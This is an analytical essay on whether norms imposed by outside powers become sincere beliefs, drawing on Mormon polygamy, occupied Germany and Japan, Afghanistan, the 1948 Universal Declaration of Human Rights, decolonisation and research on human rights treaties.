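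This looks like internalisation, although the 86 per cent partly reflects who belongs to the church. Excommunicated polygamists founded their own groups, believing that the church had given in only because of government pressure. Pew did not interview former Mormons, and about a quarter of its respondents were converts, who had joined a church that already forbade polygamy.

Members also place great trust in their leaders. In Pew's survey, 94 per cent believed that the president of the church is a prophet of God. Members who call polygamy wrong probably learned this from the church, which once taught the opposite, and from other Americans, who had always found polygamy repugnant. They probably did not work it out from their founding texts, since Mormon scripture still contains the revelation that introduced plural marriage.

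### What Germans told their occupiers

In Germany the Allies set out to abolish the Nazi party along with its laws and institutions. They created five categories of responsibility, which special courts used in trying Nazis (*Problems of Political Reeducation in West Germany, 1945-1960*). The Americans also wanted to change how Germans thought. The historian Geoffrey Giles, summarising research by Uta Gerhardt, describes a programme to wipe out authoritarianism in general, including the influence of the landed aristocracy.

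The early results were poor. In eleven surveys that the American military government (OMGUS) conducted in its zone between November 1945 and December 1946, an average of 47 per cent of respondents called National Socialism a good idea badly carried out, while 41 per cent called it a bad idea. In 1947, after the Nuremberg trial of the Nazi leaders and two years of occupation, OMGUS found that the share calling it a good idea badly carried out had risen to 52 per cent. A newspaper report of June 1949, *German View of Nazi-ism*, described that share as still growing.

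Some of these people may have been thinking of jobs and public order rather than conquest and murder, since the question did not separate the two. Others may have hidden their sympathies from an occupying army, which would make the true figure higher. Either way, Germans had not been won over by the time they got a democratic constitution in 1949.

Young Germans were the least persuaded to reject Nazism. In August 1947, 68 per cent of those under 30 called it a good idea badly carried out (Merritt and Merritt, 1970, *OMGUS Survey of Trends in Attitudes toward National Socialism (1945–47)*). Most of them had spent some of their school years under Hitler. The regime lasted only twelve years, but it had apparently given many of them a belief that survived its defeat.

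West Germans turned against Nazism in later decades, but by then the occupation had ended, the economy had recovered and a new generation had grown up. German prosecutors, not foreign ones, put Auschwitz staff on trial in Frankfurt in 1963. German law bans Nazi propaganda, so the rarity of open Nazis is not by itself good evidence of what people think.

The Allies could build on an earlier German democracy. Germany had been a republic from 1919 to 1933, and politicians from the old Catholic Centre Party helped found the Christian Democrats, the party that led West Germany's first governments. These politicians needed the Allies to defeat Hitler, but they already believed that dictatorship was wrong.

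### Women's rights in Japan's constitution

Japan's 1947 constitution promised women more than the US Constitution did. Article 24 bases marriage on mutual consent and the equal rights of husband and wife. It also requires laws on property, inheritance and divorce to respect "the essential equality of the sexes". Until then, Japanese law had subordinated wives to their husbands and organised families into households called *ie*, whose male heads had authority over the other members.

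*Equality of Men and Women in Article 24 of the Japanese Constitution* (Van den Berg, 2022) explains how Article 24 came about. In October 1945 General Douglas MacArthur, who ran the occupation, ordered the Japanese government to give women the vote, although Washington's instructions had not mentioned it. The following February he lost patience with a Japanese committee revising the constitution and gave his own staff a week to write a new one. Beate Sirota, a 22-year-old who had grown up in Tokyo and had no legal training, drafted the article on women, basing it on a clause in Germany's 1919 constitution.

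Japanese negotiators objected that Article 24 did not suit their traditions. They gave way after an American colonel told them that Sirota had "her heart set on this issue". They also had stronger reasons to cooperate: they wanted to keep the emperor and feared that the Americans would publish the draft without their agreement. The adoption of Article 24 looks like dominance when judged by timing and right of reply.

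Other evidence, however, suggests that the reforms to Japanese women's rights had origins independent of the occupation. The suffragist Ichikawa Fusae helped found a women's rights association in 1919, according to MITH's *Occupied Japan 1945*, part of an online archive at the University of Maryland. MITH also reproduces a newspaper report showing that Japanese women renewed their demand for the vote in September 1945, more than two weeks before MacArthur's order. In the 1920s a government committee had recommended giving married women legal capacity and letting women remain heads of their households. Its work was still unfinished when the war ended, because a reactionary government had come to power in 1935.

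Japanese reformers then used Article 24 to get more than they could have won alone. In parliament Kato Shizue, a socialist and veteran campaigner for women's rights, argued that the family provisions of the civil code would have to change to match the article. When conservatives on the committee revising the code asked whether the occupiers had ordered them to abolish the *ie*, the law professor Sakae Wagatsuma replied that Japanese experts on family law had long wanted to do so. Wagatsuma and a colleague threatened to resign, and the government gave in. The Americans assigned to the committee could have vetoed its decisions but only commented on and criticized them.

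The occupation ended in 1952. Two years later Nobusuke Kishi, a conservative politician, proposed amending Article 24 to restore the *ie*, and others proposed changes to the civil code. Women's organisations fought these proposals, all of which failed. The failure to amend the constitution proves little, because an amendment needs two-thirds of both houses and a referendum, but parliament could have changed the civil code by an ordinary vote.

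Older attitudes lasted much longer than the old law. The accepted reading of "individual dignity", another phrase in Article 24, came to stress a person's duties more than their rights, which the Americans had not intended. *Japanese Constitution Grants New Rights to Women* (Dickinson, 2023) notes that social and cultural barriers continued to hold women back. Van den Berg nevertheless concludes that constitutional equality is now firmly established. Migration to the cities probably helped, because it broke up the extended families that the *ie* depended on.

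### Why Germany and Japan are unusual

In the twentieth century, forcing out another state's leader did little on average to make the target country more democratic, although people who think that outsiders can impose democracy usually cite Germany and Japan. Downes and Monten (2013) reached this finding in *Forced to Be Free?* by comparing seventy such cases with similar countries that had kept their own governments. In a summary for policymakers, *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, they add that interventions by democracies did no better than interventions by dictatorships.

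Replacing only the leader was the least likely to produce a democracy. Building new institutions, for example by sponsoring elections, worked better, but only in countries that were already fairly rich, had few ethnic divisions and had some experience of representative government. Germany and Japan met these conditions. Downes and Monten note that weak and poor states are the easiest to overthrow but the least likely to become democracies afterwards. In his later book *Catastrophic Success* (2023), Downes also finds that imposed regime change makes civil war more likely.

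The political scientist Mark Peceny (2014), in *Article Review 26*, thinks the evidence that building institutions fails to promote democracy is less firm than it looks. Across all 6,618 observations in the data, efforts to build institutions are strongly associated with more democracy afterwards. The association becomes much weaker when Downes and Monten compare each target only with countries that resembled it beforehand. Peceny agrees that this comparison deserves more weight, because interveners do not choose their targets at random. But the study leaves out cases such as El Salvador in the 1980s, where the United States pushed an ally towards elections without removing its leader, and including them might change the result.

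These studies measure institutions, which can change long before beliefs do. West Germany became a democracy when about half the people in the American zone still thought Nazism had been a good idea. In Afghanistan, the new institutions collapsed before beliefs had changed to match them.

### Afghanistan loses the law

American-led forces overthrew the Taliban in 2001. The 2004 constitution gave men and women equal rights and duties before the law and reserved seats for women in parliament, and a 2009 presidential decree criminalized many forms of violence against women. Afghans wrote these laws, but their government depended on foreign soldiers and money. Some of these ideas had Afghan precedents. King Amanullah had opened schools for girls in the 1920s, and women had gained the vote in the 1960s.

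Surveys found wide support for some of these rights and much less for others. In 2013, 83 per cent of Afghans agreed that women should have the same educational opportunities as men, according to Pew Research Center. Only 35 per cent of men wanted women to have equal representation in elected office, compared with 60 per cent of women. The Asia Foundation's *2019 Afghan Survey Infographics* (2019) reports that, of 17,812 people interviewed, 87 per cent supported women's education and 76 per cent supported women working outside the home.

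In the same 2019 survey, 65 per cent said they would oppose even a peace agreement if it endangered women's education or work (The Asia Foundation's *Former U.S. Ambassador to Afghanistan Spotlights 2019 Afghan Survey*). Some people may have told interviewers what they thought foreigners wanted to hear, but this probably doesn't explain most of the answers, because so many men rejected equal representation.

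Opinion had probably changed a good deal over a generation. The Diplomat's *What Are the Social and Political Values of the Afghan People?* (2022), an interview about a later survey, notes that rebels in the 1980s said they had burned down girls' schools with local support. In that survey, 49 per cent of city dwellers and 36 per cent of rural people opposed even separating men and women at university. The laws may have had little to do with this change, since schools, broadcasting and years abroad as refugees could all have changed people's minds.

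The Taliban returned to power in August 2021 as American troops withdrew. Five years later, a UN official counted more than 100 decrees that had dismantled women's rights (Arab News' *Afghan women face grim future as aid cuts compound Taliban repression* (2026)). Girls may not attend school beyond the primary grades, except for religious education and language courses. The Taliban also bar women from most jobs and from parks and gyms (Naharnet's *Afghan women defy Taliban bans by opening secret schools, running small businesses* (2026)). In October 2026 the UN Human Rights Council unanimously urged them to lift the restrictions (Al-Monitor's *UN rights council slams Taliban's 'oppression' of women* (2026)).

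The Taliban took power by war rather than by election, so these decrees do not show that Afghans had only pretended to believe in women's rights. In 2019, 85 per cent of Afghans surveyed said they had no sympathy with the Taliban. In a University of Massachusetts survey conducted under Taliban rule, 65 per cent of men and 55 per cent of women included education among their top three priorities for women's rights.

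Actions people take in secret are better evidence because they carry a risk. ABC News' *Some Afghan women quietly defy Taliban bans* (2026) shows a girl writing on the board at a secret school in a private home in Kabul in October 2026. Parents who send a daughter to such a school are not trying to please a foreign donor, though nobody knows how many of these schools exist.

The persistence test therefore needs care, because the legal norm lapsed when the foreign pressure stopped, while the belief, at least about education, seems to have survived. That belief may not last indefinitely. Afghan children are now growing up under the Taliban's rules, and the young Germans of 1947 show how much a regime can shape beliefs through a few years of schooling.

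### When people come to believe an imposed norm

These episodes suggest that an imposed norm is more likely to become a sincere belief when local people already want it and can sustain it themselves. Japan had suffragists and law professors who supported the new norms, and Germany had surviving democrats who did. The Mormon Church had fewer internal critics of polygamy, but most members had never practised it, so they had little to give up. The church could also enforce the new rule itself after federal pressure eased. Afghanistan had many supporters of girls' education but no state that could defend them without foreign help.

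It also helps if life under the new norm goes well. The government pardoned Mormon polygamists in 1893 and made Utah a state three years later, and West Germany and Japan grew rich. Even so, conviction took decades to develop in Utah and Germany, and it probably came as much from new generations growing up as from people changing their minds. Four cases are too few to show which of these conditions matter most, and Germany and Japan are famous because they turned out well.

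William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse also use the Mormon and post-war episodes in their work on moral convergence. The episodes show that agreement produced by force can become sincere, but they don't show that people adopted the norm for good reasons. Mormons in the 1880s went to prison for polygamy and their descendants condemn it, yet there is little reason to doubt either group's sincerity. If people tend to believe whatever the winning side teaches, their sincerity is evidence of who won, but very weak evidence of who was right. Many young Germans sincerely believed in Nazism for similar reasons.

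A belief can have value even if it was first imposed by force. People who inherit a norm, hear the case against it and decide to keep it have reflected on it, even if a general imposed it on their grandparents. But they have to be free to reject it. A Mormon who publicly argued for new plural marriages after 1904 risked excommunication. In Japan, Kishi argued for the old family system in 1954 and lost, but he still became prime minister three years later.

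## The Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the end of colonial rule

Japan's negotiators had little choice about the rights that MacArthur's staff drafted for them in 1946. Critics of human rights suspect that most of the world soon had rights imposed on it in a similar way. On 10 December 1948 the UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose thirty articles range from freedom from torture to free elementary schooling. It became the model for most later human rights law, although it was not a treaty and had no legal force. If the Western powers that won the Second World War wrote it and everyone else went along, today's agreement on human rights mainly reflects the West's victory.

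The drafting records show that small states pressed for human rights while the great powers resisted, which does not fit this story well. But hundreds of millions of people still lived under colonial rule in 1948, and almost none of them had a say in the Declaration.

### The great powers' single mention of rights

The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China planned the UN in 1944 at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington. Their draft charter mentioned human rights once. The American Jewish Committee had lobbied for more, and its *Making a Difference* recalls reports that the British and Soviet delegations had refused to go further. China, the weakest of the four, wanted an explicit statement against racial discrimination, but the others rejected it (Sikkink 2015, *Latin America's Protagonist Role in Human Rights*). Churchill told Roosevelt and Stalin that the eagle should let the small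 birds sing and not care why they sang (Glendon 2003, *The Forgotten Crucible*).

Twenty of the fifty states that met in San Francisco in 1945 to finish the charter were Latin American. Many had recently become more democratic, and they resented being excluded from Dumbarton Oaks. Panama proposed adding a bill of rights that included rights to education, work and health care. The proposal failed, but the Latin Americans, joined by countries such as Lebanon and the Philippines and by religious and labour groups, got human rights mentioned in seven places in the charter, including a provision that created a Human Rights Commission.

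Sikkink doubts that the charter would have mentioned human rights without the Latin Americans, and the British government also credited them with changing the American position. Other pressures also favored including human rights. The American Jewish Committee's leaders had lobbied Roosevelt in March, and in May photographs of the liberated concentration camps shocked the delegates. Sikkink accepts that weak states are more likely to succeed when they have allies inside strong ones.

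The weak states' gains were also limited. Uruguay wanted the UN to protect rights and to be able to suspend countries that persistently violated them. The charter committed the UN only to promoting and encouraging respect for rights, so the great powers accepted new language without giving up much control.

The Latin American governments had interests of their own. The United States often cited the protection of its citizens abroad as a reason to interfere in their countries, and the governments hoped that international protection of everyone's rights would remove that excuse. Quintana (2024), in *The (Latin) American Dream?*, argues that human rights were not central to the regional organisation American states were then building. The campaign at San Francisco is therefore better evidence against the theory that great powers exported human rights than for the claim that Latin American governments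 cared about rights above all else.

### Who wrote the Declaration

The new Commission had eighteen members and was chaired by Eleanor Roosevelt, the president's widow. John Humphrey, a Canadian lawyer who ran the UN's human rights division, prepared the first draft from more than four hundred pages of constitutions and proposals. His main models were drafts submitted by Panama and Chile, and he took almost all the social and economic rights in his draft from them. The French lawyer René Cassin then reworked the text.

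The American Law Institute, a body of US lawyers, had sponsored Panama's draft during the war, but its committee included or consulted experts on Arabic, Chinese, Indian, Soviet and Latin American law, among others. Rules credited to Panama had therefore already passed through a US institution, though not through the US government.

Hernán Santa Cruz of Chile was the Commission's keenest advocate of social and economic rights, whose inclusion many people later attributed to Soviet pressure. Glendon traces his position to a Latin American tradition that combined Catholic social teaching with the ideas of the French and American revolutions. Mexico added the right to an effective legal remedy (Article 8), basing it on *amparo*, a procedure in Latin American law. Minerva Bernardino of the Dominican Republic got the equal rights of men and women into the preamble, although she represented a dictatorship.

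Hansa Mehta, an Indian campaigner for women's rights, usually gets the credit for changing "all men" to "all human beings" in Article 1. Morsink's *Article by Article* reports that the Commission accepted her side's argument about women, but adopted a British and Indian proposal that read "all people, men and women". Because of a clerical mistake, the General Assembly's committee never received that wording. It received a Belgian phrase instead, "all human beings", which the Commission had not adopted.

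According to Roth's *P.C. Chang and Charles Malik*, Charles Malik of Lebanon and Peng Chun Chang of China were the only philosophers among the drafters. Malik drew on Catholic ideas of natural law. Chang disliked the Christian language of rights and proposed the Confucian idea of *ren*, which he explained as "two-man-mindedness", a capacity to sympathise with others. The Oxford Centre for Intellectual History's *Chinese have no concept of human rights* notes that translators turned *ren* into "conscience", which is not quite what Chang meant.

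Chang and Malik both had doctorates from American universities, so they are weak evidence that China and Lebanon arrived at the idea of human rights independently. But neither man simply repeated what he had learned in America, and they disagreed on the main philosophical question.

### How "by nature" came out of Article 1

The draft that the Commission sent to the General Assembly in 1948 said that human beings "are endowed by nature with reason and conscience". Brazil proposed to say that God had created them in his image. Argentina supported the proposal, and Bolivia called belief in a supreme being the common factor in mankind. The Soviet Union opposed any mention of God.

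Count Carton de Wiart of Belgium suggested deleting "by nature" because it might start long philosophical arguments. Chang agreed. According to the United Nations minutes for 7 October 1948, he reminded the committee that the Chinese made up a large part of humanity and had different traditions from "the Christian West". He said that good manners were important in Chinese ethics but that he would not propose mentioning them, and he hoped that others would show the same restraint. National History Day's *The Origin of Human Rights* records that he later argued that believers could still find the idea of God in the article's opening words, while people with other beliefs could accept them too.

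On 11 October 1948 India and France asked Brazil to give way. Brazil's delegate repeated that most people believed in God, then withdrew the amendment "in view of the difficulties". The committee voted 26 to 4, with nine abstentions, to delete "by nature". The United Nations minutes for 11 and 12 October also record an objection from Karim Azkoul of Lebanon, who argued that if people had reason and conscience only by chance, their right to freedom would be accidental too. He proposed "by their nature" instead and lost 16 to 6. The committee then adopted Article 1 with no votes against and eight abstentions.

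Argument changed this clause, but few people changed their minds about God or human nature. Brazil gave up a sentence without changing its belief. China argued from fairness, which did not require anyone to accept Confucianism, and the argument worked because the delegates wanted a text that everyone could sign. The debate does far better on the right-of-reply test than the treaties Britain offered Brazil and Portugal a century earlier, because delegates from small countries could object and amend the text, and sometimes they won.

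### The vote of 1948

The General Assembly's committee held 81 meetings on the draft and considered 168 amendments, according to UN Library & Archives Geneva. The Assembly then adopted the Declaration by 48 votes to none. The United Nations' *International Bill of Human Rights* (1948) lists the votes, which can be grouped by region.

| Region | Members | For | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
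| Latin America and the Caribbean | 20 | 19 | 0 | 1 |
| Asia and the Middle East, with Turkey | 14 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Africa | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Western Europe and Greece, North America, Australia and New Zealand | 14 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| The Soviet Union, its allies and Yugoslavia | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 58 | 48 | 8 | 2 |

Fewer than a third of the votes in favour came from the rich Western countries and their neighbours in Europe. Latin America supplied more.

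The abstentions came from the communist states, South Africa and Saudi Arabia. The communist states objected to treating rights as something people were born with, because they held that rights depended on the social system and the laws of the state. South Africa, whose new government was introducing apartheid, had already questioned whether Article 1 should mention dignity. Saudi Arabia regarded the Declaration as anti-Islamic, according to History Today's *The UN Declaration of Human Rights*.

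Other Muslim delegates disagreed with Saudi Arabia. The most contested point was the freedom to change one's religion. According to the United Nations minutes for 10 December 1948, Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammed Zafrullah Khan, defended it by quoting a Qur'anic verse that leaves people free to believe or disbelieve. He also complained that some Christian missionaries had used their work for political ends. Egypt's delegate had reservations about the same freedom but voted for the Declaration. The dispute was therefore partly among Muslims about Islam, like the earlier debate over slavery.

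The table also shows how few Africans were represented. The UN had four African members, and a white minority ruled one of them. Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands voted for universal rights while governing most of Africa and parts of Asia. Article 2 applies the rights to people in territories that do not govern themselves, but those people could not vote on the Declaration. The process therefore passes the right-of-reply test only for the states that took part, not for colonised peoples. Even the delegates who voted were officials, and few had consulted their own populations.

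### The anthropologists' warning and the philosophers' survey

In 1947 UNESCO, the UN's agency for education and culture, sent a questionnaire about human rights to thinkers in many countries. The anthropologist Melville Herskovits wrote a reply, which the American Anthropological Association published as its *Statement on Human Rights* (1947). The *Statement* argued that people develop their personalities through their culture, so "respect for individual differences entails a respect for cultural differences". It warned against a declaration that would hold everyone to the values of Western Europe and America. Colonial governments had long justified their rule by calling other peoples backward, and Herskovits feared that a list of universal rights would give them another excuse.

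The warning was reasonable, but the principle behind it was hard to apply. If we must respect every culture, it is unclear how we could condemn Nazi Germany. The statement made an exception for governments that conquer other peoples or exclude their own citizens from government, but the anthropologist Julian Steward replied that this exception abandoned the principle. People within a culture also disagree, so Herskovits could not have known from Islamic tradition alone whether to side with Pakistan or Saudi Arabia. The American Anthropological Association later issued a declaration that took the Universal Declaration as its starting point.

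UNESCO's committee of philosophers, which included the Catholic Jacques Maritain, was more hopeful. It received replies from Gandhi, who preferred a list of duties, and from Confucian, Hindu and Muslim thinkers. It reported that people from very different traditions shared some basic principles, though they did not always express them as rights. Maritain described the result as agreement about rights "on condition that no one asks us why". France's delegate cited Maritain's view when he asked Brazil to withdraw its amendment on God.

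The survey's sample was too narrow to show that people had reached the same rights by several independent routes. The anthropologist Mark Goodale, who went through the archive for *Letters to the Contrary* (2018), found that far fewer replies had come from outside Europe and North America than UNESCO's account implied. The respondents were also mostly well-known writers and scholars, many of whom had read the same books. Agreement on a list of rights can also conceal disagreement, because people who accept a right to life for different reasons may disagree about how to apply it. Chile, for example, tried and failed to have the Declaration extend that right to unborn children.

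Agreement without shared reasons still has some value as evidence. If a Thomist, a Confucian and a secular socialist all reject torture, that conclusion does not depend on any one of their philosophies. Their agreement would be better evidence if we knew that each had rejected torture before they met at the UN.

### Racial equality and self-determination

Weak states had their clearest successes against strong ones on race and empire. The first attempt came from Japan, which was not a weak state. At the Paris peace conference in 1919 it asked for a clause on racial equality in the covenant of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. Australia, which kept out Asian immigrants, lobbied hard against it. Japan then offered a milder version that endorsed only the equality of nations and fair treatment of their citizens. This version won eleven of the seventeen votes, but President Woodrow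 Wilson, who was chairing, ruled that it needed unanimity. Hatcho (2017), in a Japanese article on the drafting of the UN Charter, contrasts Wilson's refusal with the 1945 Charter, which promises human rights "without distinction as to race".

Japan's conduct shows that a state can demand equality without extending it to others. While its diplomats argued for it in Paris, its police and soldiers were crushing an independence movement in Korea.

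India led the effort to have the Declaration ban discrimination by colour as well as race. The Indian expert Minoo Masani argued that race and colour did not always overlap. Experts from the United States, Belgium and Haiti objected that other UN bodies used a shorter list of grounds, but the drafters included "colour". Morsink points out that the strongest supporters, India, Lebanon and the Philippines, were all outside the North Atlantic.

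Self-determination, the idea that a people should choose its own government, took longer. The UN Charter asked colonial powers to develop self-government in their territories but set no date, and left them to judge when a people was ready. In 1960 seventeen countries joined the UN, sixteen of them African. That December, 43 African and Asian states proposed a declaration that called for an end to colonial rule and said that a lack of preparation should never serve as a pretext for delay. The General Assembly adopted it by 89 votes to none. Nine states abstained, including Britain, France, Portugal and the United States.

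The vote does not show that the colonial powers had been persuaded. President Eisenhower told the US delegation to abstain after the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, asked him to. But no colonial power voted against the declaration, which suggests that openly defending colonialism had become shameful. This looks like new and mostly poor states acculturating strong ones, as Goodman and Jinks argued.

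Self-determination spread against the interests of the European empires, but governments, including those of the new states, stopped applying it where it threatened their own borders. The 1960 declaration condemned any attempt to break up an existing country, so it offered little to minorities who wanted to leave one. When Biafra tried to secede from Nigeria in 1967, only five countries recognised it.

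### Did argument end the empires?

Neta Crawford, a political scientist, makes the best-known case for the power of ethical argument in *Argument and Change in World Politics* (2002). She traces five hundred years of debate about colonialism, from the Spanish conquest of the Americas to southern Africa in the twentieth century. For most of that time rulers saw conquest as normal and did not have to justify it. Critics first attacked particular abuses, such as slavery and forced labour, and each reform made the rest of colonial rule harder to defend. Institutions such as the League of Nations' mandates, which required colonial powers to report on how they governed, gave critics a place to press their case. Eventually those who wanted to keep colonies had to justify doing so.

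Many historians give more weight to power and money. Japan's victories in 1941 and 1942 destroyed the reputation of European armies in Asia, and Britain ended the war deep in debt. Rebellions made Indonesia, Indochina and Algeria expensive to hold. In 1957 Macmillan asked officials for something like a profit and loss account for each colony. The superpowers also had reasons to want the empires gone. The United States threatened to cut off aid to the Netherlands over its war in Indonesia, and the Soviet Union hoped to win allies among the new states.

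These explanations account well for when particular colonies became free, but less well for why no other country took them over. Empires had lost wars and run out of money before. After the First World War, the victors divided Germany's colonies among themselves. After the Second, they set Italy's colony of Libya on a course to independence, and when Britain and France withdrew from Africa, nobody annexed the territories they left. Superpower rivalry may explain part of this, since each side would have resisted annexation by the other, but it does not explain why both preferred to work through governments that were at least formally independent. By then, openly declaring a colony would have harmed a country's reputation more than the colony was worth.

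Portugal is a useful test because it was the poorest colonial power and kept its colonies longest. If empires ended when countries could no longer afford them, Portugal should have left early. Its late exit fits Crawford's account, because Portugal was a dictatorship where critics of empire could not campaign freely. But the end came in 1974, when army officers tired of thirteen years of war overthrew the government, which fits the other side. France had also fought in Algeria for nearly eight years, even though people in France could criticise the empire openly.

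Crawford is probably right that colonialism could not have ended everywhere, and stayed ended, without a change in what counted as legitimate rule. It is much less clear that arguments alone caused that change. Colonised people made many of the arguments, and European governments often started listening after strikes, riots or wars had shown the consequences of ignoring them. Elizabeth Anderson's idea of contention, which she developed to explain abolition, fits this case better than an account in which officials calmly weighed reasons.

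The norm has outlasted the conditions that produced it. Before Russia annexed four regions of Ukraine in 2022, it staged referendums and presented the results as the people's choice. Few outsiders believed this, but even a government willing to conquer territory thought it worth pretending that the inhabitants had consented.

### When human rights became a popular cause

The historian Samuel Moyn denies that this history is mainly about human rights. In *The Last Utopia* (2010) he argues that anticolonial leaders wanted independent states, a collective goal, whereas human rights protect individuals against the state. In his view the Declaration of 1948 had little public following, and human rights became a mass cause only in the 1970s, when many people had lost faith in socialism and in the new nations. He dates the turning point to 1977, when President Jimmy Carter made human rights part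 of American foreign policy and Amnesty International won the Nobel Peace Prize. That year the *New York Times* printed the phrase "human rights" almost five times as often as in any earlier year.

Steven Jensen's *The Making of International Human Rights* (2016) replies that Moyn skips the 1960s, when countries outside the West did much of the work on human rights. Jamaica, independent from 1962, proposed an international year for human rights and pressed for stronger ways to enforce them. Ghana, Liberia and the Philippines also took leading parts. In 1965 the General Assembly adopted a convention against racial discrimination with no votes against. It was the first UN human rights treaty with its own committee to review what governments did, and states could choose to let individuals complain to the committee. Jensen thinks the convention's adoption broke a long deadlock over two broader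 treaties, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic and social rights. The Assembly adopted both unanimously in 1966. openDemocracy's *How human rights went global* takes this as a sign that the abstentions of 1948 were not final, though the votes don't show whether states obeyed the treaties.

Moyn and Jensen are partly answering different questions. Moyn's case is strongest for the public in rich Western countries, because newspaper coverage and Amnesty membership are good evidence about that public. They are weak evidence about who wrote the rules, and Jensen has better evidence on that question. If both are right, non-Western diplomats helped to build human rights law before Western publics took it up, and Western governments then promoted it abroad with aid and criticism. People in poorer countries who first heard of human rights in the 1980s may well have encountered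 them as a Western cause, even though states like their own had helped to write the law.

Jensen's evidence about governments also needs some caution. Ghana had imprisoned opponents without trial since 1958, and the main event of Jamaica's international year, a conference in 1968, took place in Tehran under the shah's dictatorship. In 1962 the General Assembly had asked for two sets of rules, one against racial discrimination and one against religious intolerance. The rules on race, which mostly embarrassed South Africa, the colonial powers and the United States, became a treaty in three years. The rules on religion, which would have constrained many of the new states and the communist ones as well, took until 1981 and produced only a declaration with no legal force.

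## Human rights after the treaties were signed: rewards, criticism and argument compared

The UN General Assembly adopted two human rights treaties without a dissenting vote in 1966. More than 170 states have since ratified the treaty on civil and political rights, but some of them still torture people routinely. Outsiders have offered some of these governments rewards, publicly criticised others, and merely argued with the rest. By comparing the results, political scientists have come closer to measuring the relative effects of these mechanisms than historians of slavery or footbinding could. Their findings suggest that large rewards change laws far more often than argument does, but provide much less evidence about practice and very little about belief.

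### How a norm gains momentum

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, argue that a successful norm passes through three stages. First, campaigners called norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments to adopt it. Once enough governments have done so, a "norm cascade" begins, and others follow because they feel pressure to conform, want legitimacy abroad, or have leaders who care about their own standing. Finally, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it. On this account, persuasion matters most at the start, while what Goodman and Jinks call acculturation matters more later.

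By 1930, more than eighty years after American campaigners met at Seneca Falls, twenty states had given women the vote, all under strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. About 48 more followed in the next twenty years, including some with no domestic campaign. New Zealand, Australia and Finland all gave women the vote well before Britain and the United States did, so the great powers did not lead this change.

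Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a cascade rarely starts before about a third of states have adopted the norm, although some states count for more than others. By May 1997, 60 countries, about a third of the total, supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines. In the middle of that year France and Britain, which both made landmines, decided to support a treaty banning them. By the end of the year about 120 countries had signed it, but the United States had not.

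The one-third rule is a pattern in past successes and is not much use for prediction. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that nobody has explained why tipping happens or when to expect it. Some states in the suffrage cascade, such as Israel and South Korea, were also new. They gave women the vote from the start and had no old rule of their own to overturn.

### Ratifying a treaty and keeping it

In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui compared treaty ratification with repression between 1976 and 1999. Governments that ratified more human rights treaties did not treat their people better afterwards, and sometimes treated them worse. Ratifying made a government look respectable, and hardly anyone would punish it for breaking its word. But countries with more links to international campaigning groups tended to improve, so activists may have been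 able to make use of promises that governments were not keeping.

Beth Simmons explains how treaties can improve human rights in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009). A treaty forces an issue onto a government's agenda and gives local lawyers and campaigners something to cite. Simmons therefore expected treaties to matter little in stable democracies, where people need them less, or in harsh dictatorships, where people cannot organise. Her results roughly fit this. For example, ratifying the Convention against Torture was associated with less torture in countries that were partly democratic or moving towards democracy, but there was no clear association elsewhere.

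Governments that ratify may already intend to improve. Simmons tried to allow for this by predicting ratification from factors such as how many neighbouring countries had ratified, which should affect whether a government signs without directly affecting how it runs its prisons. The correction is imperfect because neighbours can influence prisons too. If Simmons is right, treaties work much as Article 24 did in Japan, where the text may come from abroad but local people decide what to do with it. This leaves more room for reflection than threats or rewards from other states do.

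Christopher Fariss questions the measurements behind the ratification gap. Many studies use the Political Terror Scale, whose coders read the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department and score each country from 1, where torture is rare, to 5, where the state terrorises the whole population. Average scores hardly improved for decades. In *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014), Fariss argues that monitors had become stricter. They had more sources, looked in more places and counted abuses that earlier reports had passed over, such as police beatings, so a government could behave a little better every year and keep the same score.

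To correct for this, Fariss built a statistical model that estimates a government's true behaviour from several kinds of imperfect records. Some are scores based on annual reports. Others are lists of massacres and genocides, which researchers update as new evidence appears, so the standard for including an event should stay roughly constant. If the scores stay flat while massacres become rarer, the model attributes the difference to stricter monitoring. On this measure, respect for human rights has improved since about 1980, and states that ratified the Convention against Torture behave better than states that did not.

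David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov object that the improvement in Fariss's model comes mainly from the lists of massacres. A government can stop massacring villagers and still torture suspects, so the model is weak evidence that torture has declined. It gives stronger grounds for doubting that treaties make repression worse, because ratification and scrutiny grew over the same decades, and closer scrutiny would make the states that ratified look worse even if the treaties did no harm.

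### Membership as a reward

Laws are easier to observe than torture. *International Actors on the Domestic Scene* (Kelley, 2004) used minority laws to compare rewards with persuasion in Latvia, Estonia, Slovakia and Romania, which all had large ethnic minorities and hoped to join the European Union. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) sent envoys to argue for better minority laws, but it could not offer membership as a reward because all four countries already belonged. The EU and the Council of Europe, a separate body that promotes democracy and human rights, could also refuse to admit a country until it changed a particular law.

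Kelley divided the legislation of 1991 to 1999 into 64 cases, each covering one issue under one government, and interviewed 76 officials and experts. In 25 cases the European organisations used only argument, praise and criticism, and just two of these produced a law that fully met international standards. In 19 cases they added a membership condition, and almost three-quarters of these produced such a law. The organisations did not get involved in the other 20 cases, and in four of those the government met the standards at least in part.

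The difference was largest where domestic opposition was strong. In those cases, Kelley's model predicts a fully satisfactory law 3 per cent of the time after persuasion alone and 57 per cent of the time after a membership condition.

Estonia's stateless children are an example. Most were the children of Russian speakers who settled there in Soviet times, and from 1992 the OSCE urged Estonia to give them citizenship. In April 1997 the prime minister said his government would not change the principles of the citizenship law. In July an EU report on Estonia's readiness to join called for a change. The government agreed to propose one in December, days before EU leaders chose which countries to negotiate with. The amendments failed twice in parliament in early 1998, then passed in December 1998, a month after another EU report criticised the delay. One member told Kelley she changed her vote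 because of the link to EU membership.

Romania's experience suggests that a government may not keep its promises if outsiders reward it too early. The Council of Europe admitted Romania in 1993, after the country had promised a law on national minorities. Despite years of reminders, Romania never passed one.

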